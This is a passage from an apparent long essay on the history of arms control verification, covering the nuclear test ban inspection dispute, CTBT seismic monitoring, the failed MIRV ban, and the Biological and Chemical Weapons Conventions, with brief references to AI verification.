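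The voluntary halt in testing lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union began the largest test series in its history. It had clearly been preparing for some time. The American weapons laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case this looked like preparation for a test. An American panel later concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the halt. That work shortened the Soviet Union's breakout time without breaking its promise, and even perfect detection of explosions would have missed it.

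### Three inspections or eight

By the end of 1962 the quarrel had narrowed to a few numbers. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* dates the Soviet offer of three inspections a year to August 1960, in answer to an American request for 20. The two sides then moved as follows:

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 to mid-1961 | 20 a year | 3 a year |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
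| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | still required inspections | none |

A misunderstanding about the number of inspections made matters worse. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered to accept two to four, so he thought he was agreeing to an American proposal when he offered two or three. Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, dated 28 December 1962, that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Khrushchev answered that he considered inspections unnecessary and had made his offer only for the sake of an agreement.

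In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963), Dean explained how the United States calculated the number of inspections it wanted. The goal was to inspect one in every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists expected no more than 60 such events a year, which meant 12 inspections, and American scientists expected up to 100, which meant 20. If a government hid five tests among 60 unidentified events and inspectors chose sites at random, 12 inspections would give them about a two-in-three chance of visiting at least one test site. Three inspections would give them a little under a one-in-four chance. Inspectors who visited a test site might still not find proof there.

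But the number of unidentified events was falling as seismologists learned more. By August 1962, American research suggested that only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union would be of magnitude 4.75 or above. At one inspection for every five events, that would require two or three inspections a year, which is what Khrushchev offered a few months later. The comparison isn't quite fair to the Americans, because their latest draft also banned smaller tests, which would have produced more suspicious events. Dean also argued that a country with only three inspections would hardly dare use them, for fear of having none left when it needed one. Still, the difference between the two governments' positions was smaller than the scientific uncertainty.

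*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that Kennedy would consider six inspections, or even five, if the two sides could agree on how to conduct them. Khrushchev had another reason to refuse. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This concern is the security side of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had seen inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Kennedy promised not to use inspections to collect other information, but the Soviet Union had no way to check that promise.

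### The treaty of 1963 and the tests it allowed

When the final talks opened in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The negotiators turned to a partial ban and finished it in ten days. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any other nuclear explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It has no verification provisions. Each government expected to rely on its own aircraft, instruments and intelligence.

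The treaty's scope mostly matched what the parties could detect. An American panel had warned in 1962 that tests in outer space would be hard to detect, but the three powers still banned them. They may have worried less about undetected tests in space because such tests were harder to carry out and underground testing remained legal.

Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the next three decades, about one a week. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of new weapons. ACDA's *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a declassified paper from the American arms control agency, gives the official explanation that the treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how to verify a ban on them.

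That explanation is plausible for Kennedy himself. He had repeatedly lowered the number of inspections he wanted, and he told his envoy to try for a full ban before settling for a partial one. He feared that many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the United States would be in more danger without a test ban than with one.

Other parts of the American government wanted to keep testing however well a ban could be verified. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that superiority in nuclear weapons required energetic testing "in all environments". They accepted the partial treaty on condition that the United States continued extensive underground testing, and the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that officials were preparing higher-yield underground tests the month the treaty was signed. Richards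 and Zavales doubt that a full ban could have won the two-thirds of the Senate it needed, even if Khrushchev had accepted the number of inspections the United States wanted. The Soviet military had also pressed for testing.

The leaders probably disliked the outcome, while their weapons establishments were content with it. Uncertain verification helped the establishments because it gave them an argument against a ban that did not depend on wanting new weapons. Some of the bargaining was for show. In 1962 Kennedy considered backing a British inspection plan that he expected Moscow to reject, so that Moscow would take the blame.

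### Seismology without a treaty

One benefit of the failure to identify underground tests was more American funding for seismology. Annual federal support for basic seismology had been about $0.7 million. In 1959 a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner proposed about $18 million a year for better instruments and research, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. The government funded the increase through a programme called Vela, which had a seismic branch, Vela Uniform, and another that developed satellites to detect explosions in space.

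Vela paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismic stations. Scientists could now compare records from many countries, and these records also helped establish the theory of plate tectonics. Seismologists soon found that the direction of first motion was a poor test, because background noise often hid the start of the signal. They found a better one by comparing two kinds of wave.

Body waves travel through the Earth's interior, while surface waves travel along its surface. Earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions with equally strong body waves. For example, an underground explosion in the Aleutian Islands produced surface waves with a magnitude of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same body waves should have produced about 6.1. Each whole step in magnitude means a tenfold difference in the size of the waves, so the explosion was easy to distinguish from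 an earthquake.

This discovery came too late for the talks of 1963. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, even without the network designed in Geneva. That network would have performed about ten times better than the United States required. But much of the progress came from recording the underground tests that the partial treaty allowed. An earlier ban would have left scientists with fewer explosions to study, though they could have used chemical explosions and earthquakes.

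Better seismology did not soon lead to a wider treaty. American officials again recommended a full ban in the late 1970s, and National Security Archive documents show that President Carter's advisers called it central to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The talks on that ban failed too. Meanwhile, scientists kept preparing for a treaty that their governments had not agreed to negotiate.

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, at Sweden's suggestion. Its members came from Western, communist and neutral countries, and their task was to design an international exchange of seismic data, not to negotiate a ban. They tested their designs in increasingly large trials, exchanging summary measurements in 1984 and full recordings of the seismic waves in 1991. A third trial, which started in 1995, became the working prototype for the 1996 treaty's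 network.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 dealt with a narrower problem. In 1974 the superpowers had agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified the treaty, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. The dispute arose largely because the rock at the two countries' test sites differed. By the formulas above, someone who used the Nevada formula without correction would estimate a legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan at about 470 kilotons. The Americans did make a correction, but experts disagreed about how large it should be.

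Each country therefore let the other measure one of its explosions, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and physicists calculate the yield from how fast it shortens, which they measure with electrical pulses. The American government claimed this was accurate to within about 30 per cent for large explosions. The Soviet Union preferred seismic measurements, which the Americans said could be wrong by a factor of two, so that a 150-kiloton test might appear to be anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. That year, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment thought seismologists could reduce the error to a factor of about 1.5, or less if they first recorded explosions of known size.

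The experiment gave both sides such explosions and showed that foreign scientists could work at a secret test site without learning everything about the bomb. In 1990 the two governments agreed on a new verification protocol that allowed both methods, and the 1974 treaty came into force. The science had helped, and so had Mikhail Gorbachev. Under him, the Soviet government let American technicians into its nuclear test site, though it had rejected three inspections in 1963.

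### A working network and a treaty not in force

Negotiations on a full ban began in Geneva in January 1994. The Cold War was over, and the United States and Russia had stopped testing. The negotiators could also draw on decades of seismic research and a tested system of data exchange. This precedent appeals to people who want research on AI verification to start before a treaty. The negotiators finished the text in about two and a half years. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an anniversary article from a doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, recounts that the Geneva conference could not reach the required consensus, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996.

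The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. Its monitoring system includes 170 seismic stations, coincidentally the same number as in the plan negotiators discussed in 1960. Fifty send data continuously to an international centre, and the other 120 supply recordings on request to help identify an event. Other stations monitor sound in the air and oceans or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

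Richards and Zavales give a detection threshold of about magnitude 3.25 for Europe, Asia and North America. That corresponds to roughly 0.15 kilotons under the later Nevada formula, although scientists derived the formula from larger explosions. A cavity that weakened the signal tenfold might raise the smallest detectable yield to about 1.5 kilotons. A state could still hide a very small test, but would have trouble hiding the larger tests needed to develop a powerful new weapon.

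The network has had few real tests to detect. Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* lists six by North Korea between 2006 and 2017. The network recorded all six, including the first, which was smaller than a kiloton and took place before the network was complete. But in May 1998 India announced two explosions of less than a kiloton for which foreign seismologists found no signal.

The treaty has wide support but cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle* (Persico, 2026) reported 188 signatories and 179 ratifications in July. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported at the start of September that nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India,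 Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Opposition to the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was only partly about verification. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents argued that small tests might escape detection and that the United States might one day need to test its own weapons to be sure they worked. Better seismometers could address only the first objection. Monitoring also could not resolve India's objection that the treaty let the established nuclear powers keep their weapons without a timetable for giving them up.

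Most governments have stopped testing anyway. There have been fewer than a dozen nuclear tests in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 before then. The treaty probably helped, because it made testing politically damaging and its monitoring network made tests hard to hide. But the United States and Russia had stopped before the treaty existed, so monitoring can't be the whole explanation.

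This restraint is now less secure. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny, and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Russia replied that it would resume only if the United States did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The monitoring network also depends on government funding, and The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems threaten its work. Inspectors might help settle accusations about tests too small for distant instruments to identify, but no country can demand an inspection until the treaty enters into force.

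## Multiple-warhead missiles and the ban that was not agreed

A ban on missiles with several warheads became harder to check over time, unlike a nuclear test ban, which became easier to check as seismology improved. At the end of the 1960s, the United States could probably have used radar and satellites to tell whether the Soviet Union was developing such missiles. Once both countries had tested and installed them, neither could verify a ban without inspecting the other's missiles up close.

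A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, is a missile payload of several nuclear warheads, each aimed at its own target. After the main rocket burns out, a small steerable stage releases the warheads one at a time and adjusts its course between releases. An older design, the MRV, also carries several warheads but can't aim them separately.

President Johnson authorised the American programme in January 1965. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, explains that officials justified it as a hedge against Soviet anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to shoot down incoming warheads. Several warheads per missile could overwhelm such a defence. They were also cheap, because the United States could double or triple its warheads without building new silos.

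### Why MIRVs reward striking first

Suppose two countries each keep 100 missiles in 100 underground silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the missile inside. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker must fire all 100 of its missiles to target every silo. It would destroy about 80 missiles and have none of its own left, while the other country would still have about 20.

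With three warheads on each missile, the attacker needs only 34 missiles to aim one warhead at every silo. With 67, it can aim two at each silo, which leaves a silo a 4 per cent chance of surviving (0.2 × 0.2).

| Attack | Attacker's missiles left | Victim's missiles left |
|---|---|---|
| One warhead per missile, one aimed at each silo | 0 | 20 |
| Three warheads per missile, one aimed at each silo | 66 (198 warheads) | 20 (60 warheads) |
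| Three warheads per missile, two aimed at each silo | 33 (99 warheads) | 4 (12 warheads) |

The 80 per cent figure is invented, and less accurate warheads would make attacking less attractive. But a missile with three warheads is both a better weapon and a better target, because one incoming warhead can destroy all three. In a crisis, each government knows the other can make the same calculation, so waiting looks dangerous even to a government that doesn't want a war.

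Real arsenals were less vulnerable than this, because both countries also had missiles on submarines. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, made this point in April 1970, according to the National Security Archive's *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973). He added that early-warning systems might let a country launch its missiles before an attack arrived, so that the attacker hit empty silos. But under such a policy, a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

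### What each side could see from outside

A long-range missile test is hard to hide. In April 1969 the American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, could tell President Nixon about recent Soviet test flights of the SS-9, a very large missile (*Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon*, 1969). American officials expected radar and satellites to reveal a MIRV test in the same way.

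A missile in its silo reveals much less, because it looks the same from above whether it carries one warhead or three. An inspector would need to get close to tell the difference, perhaps with the kind of radiation-sensitive instrument that Potter (1977) mentions.

In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a secret memo of 13 March 1970, State Department official Ronald Spiers concluded that the United States couldn't adequately verify a ban on deployment alone, except perhaps by inspecting the warheads of randomly chosen missiles, which Moscow would almost certainly refuse. But he concluded that it could verify a ban on flight tests. He wanted the test ban to cover MRVs too, and wanted both countries to announce permitted launches in advance and fire them along agreed routes.

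A test ban works because armed forces are reluctant to rely on a weapon they haven't tested, so it does much less to restrain a country that has already finished testing. Spiers thought a test ban could still stop the Soviet Union, though the Defense Department disagreed. He wrote that the United States had already tested enough to deploy MIRVs with confidence, so he expected Moscow to object. He called this a problem of negotiation, not verification, "at least so far as we are concerned".

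The test ban also posed a verification problem for Moscow, because it would not have helped Soviet leaders find out whether the Americans were installing MIRVs that already worked. Spiers also wanted to ban the test flights that show whether existing weapons remain reliable, which might have gradually reduced American confidence in those weapons. But the United States would have started with a large advantage.

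### Nineteen months

The United States first tested a MIRV on 16 August 1968. Johnson's government was about to open the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union. It didn't ask its negotiators to propose a MIRV ban, but told them to refer any Soviet proposal for one to Washington. Later that month Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not begin as planned.

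Nixon took office in January 1969 and did not start talks until November. Kieninger reports that the United States had flown seven MIRV tests on its Minuteman missile by June and had scheduled another 21 for the following year. Senator Edward Brooke asked Nixon in April for a moratorium on tests. Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, advised against it because it would limit the president's options.

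Gerard Smith, who ran the arms control agency and would lead the American delegation, wanted to freeze everything, including MIRVs and ABMs. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*, he warned in July 1969 that a narrow agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". He also thought a broad freeze would be easier to check. If neither country could build new missiles, any sign of construction would suggest a violation.

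Laird accepted in June that a MIRV ban was in the American interest, but by September he opposed it, arguing that the United States couldn't monitor Soviet missile defences well enough. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary. Nixon sided with the opponents and forbade Smith to offer the freeze. When exploratory talks opened in Helsinki, the American delegation wasn't allowed to raise MIRVs, and the Soviet delegation didn't raise them either.

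Spiers wrote his memo 19 months after the first test. A test ban agreed early in that period would have stopped both countries before they had a reliable weapon. By March 1970, a ban could stop only the Soviet Union at that stage.

### The proposals of April 1970

In March, Nixon had asked officials to prepare four negotiating options. Three of them permitted MIRVs, as the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* shows. The United States nevertheless proposed a MIRV ban when negotiations began in Vienna in April, and the Soviet Union responded by proposing a different ban.

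| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | banned | allowed |
| Production | allowed | banned |
| Deployment | banned | banned |
| On-site inspection | required | none |

Each government had good reason to refuse the other's plan. The American plan would have stopped Soviet scientists from testing a MIRV while American factories went on making one that worked. If the deal had collapsed, the United States would have had a much shorter breakout time, because it could have installed its stockpile while the Soviet Union was still starting its tests. The Soviet plan would have let Soviet scientists catch up, and it would have required the United States to trust a promise about production in factories that no American could enter.

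The United States also set further conditions, which according to arms control specialist Michael Krepon's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) were inspections of Soviet anti-aircraft missile sites, limits on improving those missiles, and the dismantling of early-warning radars. These had some technical basis. Spiers feared that if the Soviet Union had large radars across the country, it could secretly turn anti-aircraft missiles into a defence against American warheads. The United States would then need MIRVs to get through. But the extra conditions also made a Soviet refusal even more likely.

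The American delegation tried to narrow the gap. One member later told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that the delegation had asked to add a ban on production while keeping the rest of the proposal, including inspections, but Washington refused.

A presidential advisory committee under John McCloy, a veteran of earlier disarmament talks, also pressed for a ban. It told Nixon that American intelligence could monitor limits on both MIRVs and ABMs without inspectors. McCloy doubted that the Soviet Union would still agree to give up MIRVs if the two sides left them out of the main negotiation. In November, when the Soviet delegation renewed its offer to ban production and deployment, the committee suggested adding a ban on flight tests, according to a document held by the National Security Archive. The United States could have checked the testing ban from outside the Soviet Union. The committee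 pointed out that the United States had never offered a test ban without on-site inspection.

### The arsenals that followed

The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970. The first SALT agreement, signed in May 1972, limited missile launchers but not warheads. It let the Soviet Union keep more missiles, and the Nixon administration counted on MIRVs to make up the difference. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, calculated that 1,710 American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, against about 3,700 on the Soviet side.

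This lead depended on the Soviet Union not having MIRVs. It began testing them in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. American officials had foreseen the danger. Spiers noted that the SS-9 could carry seven times the payload of a Minuteman, and forecast that without limits the Soviet Union might have 4,600 warheads by the end of the 1970s, 3,300 of them able to destroy silos. The American force would pass 7,000 by 1976. Krepon writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that MIRVs helped push the superpowers' arsenals past 10,000 warheads.

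By 1973 Kissinger wanted limits on MIRVs. He told the new head of the American delegation that matching the Soviet Union would not help, because it "just makes it a first strike world again". In May he proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept the ones it had. Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, flatly rejected this. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

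The following March, Brezhnev proposed limits of 1,100 missiles with MIRVs for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union. Kissinger recalls in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* that he considered the gap too small. In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Ford settled on 1,320 each, but they still had to work out how to count these missiles. When Kissinger briefed Ford two months later, he put the verification of MIRV limits first among four unresolved issues (Kissinger, 1975, *Meeting of the National Security Council*).

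Kissinger told reporters in December 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". In 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. Krepon finds these regrets less than candid, because in July 1970 Kissinger had sent Nixon a memo explaining that American silos would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union followed the American example.

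The two governments eventually agreed to a ban in January 1993, when Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed START II, which prohibited MIRVs on land-based missiles. By then both countries accepted on-site inspection, so they could check the warheads on deployed missiles. But Russia ratified START II in 2000 on the condition that the 1972 treaty limiting ABMs stayed in force. After the United States left the 1972 treaty in June 2002, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, and the ban never took effect.

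### Did either government want a ban?

One explanation is lock-in. Both countries would have been safer without MIRVs, but they failed to agree on a ban while it would have been easy to verify, and afterwards neither could safely give up its MIRVs. A rival explanation is that neither government wanted a ban, so each proposed one that it expected the other to refuse. Krepon takes this second view. He thinks verification played some part in the American decision, but that hard-liners in both capitals mainly wanted to stay free to build MIRVs.

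The evidence about the American government is strong. In June 1969, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Nixon told his advisers to raise on-site inspection and, "if you give it away get something for it". At the review meeting in July, Kissinger said inspection was important for a ban on deployment but asked whether a ban on testing needed it. He had therefore distinguished between the two bans nine months before the United States demanded inspection for both. Kieninger concludes that Kissinger added the demand to make sure Moscow would say no. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, thought so too. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the proposal gave the administration "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations".

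The United States had used inspection in this way before. McCloy recalled at the July meeting that in earlier talks the Americans had pressed harder for inspections the more the Soviet Union resisted, even though American nuclear officials and members of Congress were reluctant to admit inspectors to their own country. Soviet refusals won the United States some credit and spared it from having to decide whether to let inspectors in.

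A demand for verification is more likely to be a pretext if it doesn't match what the other side could hide. Inspectors would have been essential for checking warheads in silos, but the State Department and McCloy's committee both thought the United States could check a test ban without them. The administration's public case was also inconsistent. In *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), it called deployment one of the "most verifiable activities" when describing the American proposal and "essentially unverifiable" when describing the Soviet one.

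Some of the Pentagon's doubts may still have been sincere. The Soviet Union was already testing MRVs, and experts disagreed about how close these were to MIRVs. If Soviet scientists had already learned most of what they needed, a test ban would have come too late to stop them.

Soviet intentions are harder to judge, partly because Kieninger's history relies mainly on American documents and partly because Washington never made the offer that would have settled the question. The Soviet delegation said nothing about MIRVs in Helsinki, and its later offer left the Soviet Union free to test. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, doubted that Moscow would have accepted a MIRV ban together with a sharp limit on ABMs. But the American delegate who spoke to WGBH said senior Soviet officials had told him that their government would have agreed to a test ban, even though the United States had tested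 MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not.

In 1969 and 1970, Nixon and Kissinger preferred a race to a ban because they expected the United States to stay ahead. Laird later defended the decision on the grounds that the Soviet Union was deploying new missiles quickly, Congress was hostile to defence spending, and MIRVs were the only affordable response. Better radar would not have addressed any of these reasons, so the record doesn't support the idea that two willing governments failed to agree because they couldn't check on each other.

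Lock-in better describes what happened after 1973. Kissinger had misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up, and by the time he wanted limits, the United States had given up the easiest way to check them. A ban in 1969 would have required Nixon to give up an advantage he expected to keep. When he learned he couldn't keep it, he had much less to offer in exchange for a ban, and Soviet leaders had little reason to stop while only the Americans had MIRVs.

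## The Biological Weapons Convention and other deals without inspection

On 10 April 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits states from developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins as weapons. The convention included no means of checking that either country obeyed it. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme until it was the largest in history. In 1991 the two countries made another deal without inspection, on short-range nuclear weapons, and got rid of thousands of them.

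### A weapon the United States could do without

Diplomats had usually negotiated over biological and chemical weapons together. In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, and the United States supported it. According to the U.S. State Department's official history of the convention, the United States thought biological weapons were an easier case because armies had used chemical weapons in modern war, and many states kept some to deter an attack or to retaliate. These states would be reluctant to give up their chemical weapons without reliable assurance that others had done the same.

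President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the military to dispose of its stocks, without asking Moscow for anything in return. Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) attributes his decision partly to the success of nuclear deterrence and partly to how impractical germs were as strategic weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops. A country with nuclear weapons could also threaten nuclear retaliation for a germ attack.

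American trials in the Pacific during the 1960s suggested that germs sprayed from aircraft could infect people over a very large area. Some government science advisers thought this was a reason to stop, because a cheap weapon of mass destruction would help poor countries more than a nuclear superpower. Biological weapons therefore had little value to the United States in particular, but nobody in Washington could be sure that Soviet generals agreed.

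Countries were unlikely to agree to inspections in 1972. EBSCO's *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972* cites Cold War resistance to admitting foreign observers to military facilities. Inspectors would also have struggled to tell weapons work from medical work, because both can use the same laboratories and fermentation tanks. The convention bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, but it sets no numerical limits. It allows a laboratory to grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, even though the cultures can be identical.

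The Soviet Union dropped its objection to a separate treaty in March 1971, and the UN General Assembly approved the text that December by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the controls were inadequate. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Even so, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, most arms control specialists believed that the convention had ended biological warfare.

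### Biopreparat

In 1973 and 1974, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which officially developed medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, once its deputy director, later estimated that the Soviet weapons programme employed about 60,000 people at its height, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to breed antibiotic-resistant strains. By Alibek's account, a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production. Since the plant could start up when war threatened, an inspector who looked only for stockpiled weapons might have missed most of the danger.

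The first strong evidence of a Soviet violation came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people in the city. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1980 the United States accused the Soviet Union of a possible violation, but it had no right to send inspectors, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Researchers could not visit the city until the 1990s, when they showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

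Satellites could photograph the buildings but not the work inside them, so the West learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked on it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Alibek left for the United States in 1992. Their testimony gave the American and British governments enough evidence to press Mikhail Gorbachev and then Boris Yeltsin, who acknowledged the programme in 1992. The three governments agreed that year to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its military biological laboratories.

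Many Soviet officials had assumed that the United States was cheating too. American counterintelligence may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a retired American diplomat, has written that the FBI used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American germ weapons programme. In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that visited four American sites, including a former weapons plant in Arkansas. He concluded that the Americans had ended their germ weapons programme more than 20 years earlier.

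Suspicion of the United States only partly explains the Soviet programme. Leading Soviet biologists had told the government that genetic engineering would make new weapons possible, and they wanted money for a science in which their country had fallen behind. But without inspections, the United States couldn't disprove the claim that it was cheating, and that claim made the programme easier to justify.

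### Why nobody added inspections later

The parties tried to repair the convention in stages. In 1986 they agreed to exchange data about their biological facilities each year. This was a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces suspicion without limiting what a state may build. In 1992 and 1993 a group of experts studied possible verification methods, and in 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol, a legally binding addition to the convention.

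Both sides of the debate could draw evidence from Iraq, where UN inspectors uncovered a biological weapons programme but needed wide powers, access to trade records and several years to do it. After the Gulf War of 1991, the inspectors had far greater powers there than any treaty was likely to grant. They visited a plant that Iraq said made animal feed, but could not prove that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin. Their breakthrough came from import records, which showed that Iraq had bought tonnes more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. In July 1995, more than four years after the inspections began, Iraq admitted that it had had an offensive programme.

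The draft protocol of 2001 was much milder. Governments would have declared their most relevant sites, such as biological defence laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have made short visits to some of them and investigated suspected violations when a party asked. In July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the whole approach. He argued that the protocol would not make violations easier to detect, would endanger American defence and commercial secrets, and could weaken controls on exports to suspected weapons makers.

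The first two objections match the two sides of Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off. The American government thought the draft failed on both, since a cheater could move its work to an undeclared building while honest laboratories and drug companies exposed their own work to inspectors. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive. They had a point, because a mismatch between a site's declared purpose and its equipment could justify a closer look. But the visits might also have raised many suspicions about honest laboratories, few of which anyone could have settled.

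The United States also had a particular reason for secrecy. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small germ production plant from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. The government described this as defensive research, which the convention allows. If another country had done the same work in secret, Washington would probably have suspected a violation. Inspections could have given other governments a reason to ask about such projects, but might also have shown them which attacks the United States was least prepared for.

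Other governments also had disagreements, particularly over export controls, but they stopped negotiating on the protocol after the United States rejected it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that a working group met in August 2026 with compliance and verification among its seven subjects. The group made some progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science but was still divided over controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology. It had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a review conference in 2027.

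### In what sense the parties are trapped

Any party can leave the convention with three months' notice. None wants to be the country that gives up a ban on germ warfare, since others would assume it meant to make the weapons. A majority can amend the treaty, but an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so the governments that others worry about most could refuse inspections. In practice the parties seek consensus, which lets a few of them block a stronger text.

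The existing complaint procedure doesn't help much. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, only Russia has ever used it, in 2022, to support a debunked claim about American weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The Security Council voted down Russia's request for an investigation. If there had been a serious accusation against Russia instead, Russia alone could have vetoed an investigation.

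The convention is therefore too weak to reassure its members, but they value it too much to abandon it. The 1972 treaty is probably not the main obstacle to a stronger agreement, although the situation resembles lock-in, where a weak agreement gets in the way of a better one. Without the treaty, negotiators would still have faced secret defence work, anxious drug companies and equipment with both civilian and military uses. The treaty also gave Britain and the United States firmer grounds for confronting Gorbachev about the Soviet programme, which would otherwise have been distasteful but legal.

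### Chemical weapons and the price of waiting

When governments separated biological from chemical weapons, they promised to keep negotiating a chemical weapons ban, which took more than 20 years. In the meantime, Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and the superpowers kept tens of thousands of tonnes of them. An unverified chemical ban might have prevented some of this, or it might have left the countries that complied without a deterrent.

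The Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspection until 1987, when Gorbachev's government accepted the American demand for short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, with no right of refusal. The United States then had to consider what foreign inspectors might see in its own military plants, and retreated from its original demand. The final text lets the host cover sensitive equipment as long as it makes a reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors' concerns another way. Governments also held practice inspections at chemical plants during the negotiations, and the chemical industry helped to work out rules it could accept.

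The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. The convention has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1972 | 1993 |
| Declarations | yearly data exchange, often incomplete | compulsory, for weapons and many civilian plants |
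| Routine inspections | none | weapons sites and civilian plants |
| Response to a suspicion | complaint to the Security Council | inspection at short notice |
| Permanent staff | a handful | about 500 |

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention watched the parties destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, the last of them in the United States in July 2023. They were less successful with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces kept using chemical weapons. In 2026, the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the destruction in August of 42 more munitions left over from the former Assad government. It also accused Russia of killing and poisoning people with Novichok nerve agents and of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine.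 No party requested a short-notice inspection in the convention's first 25 years, although these inspections are meant for investigating such suspicions.

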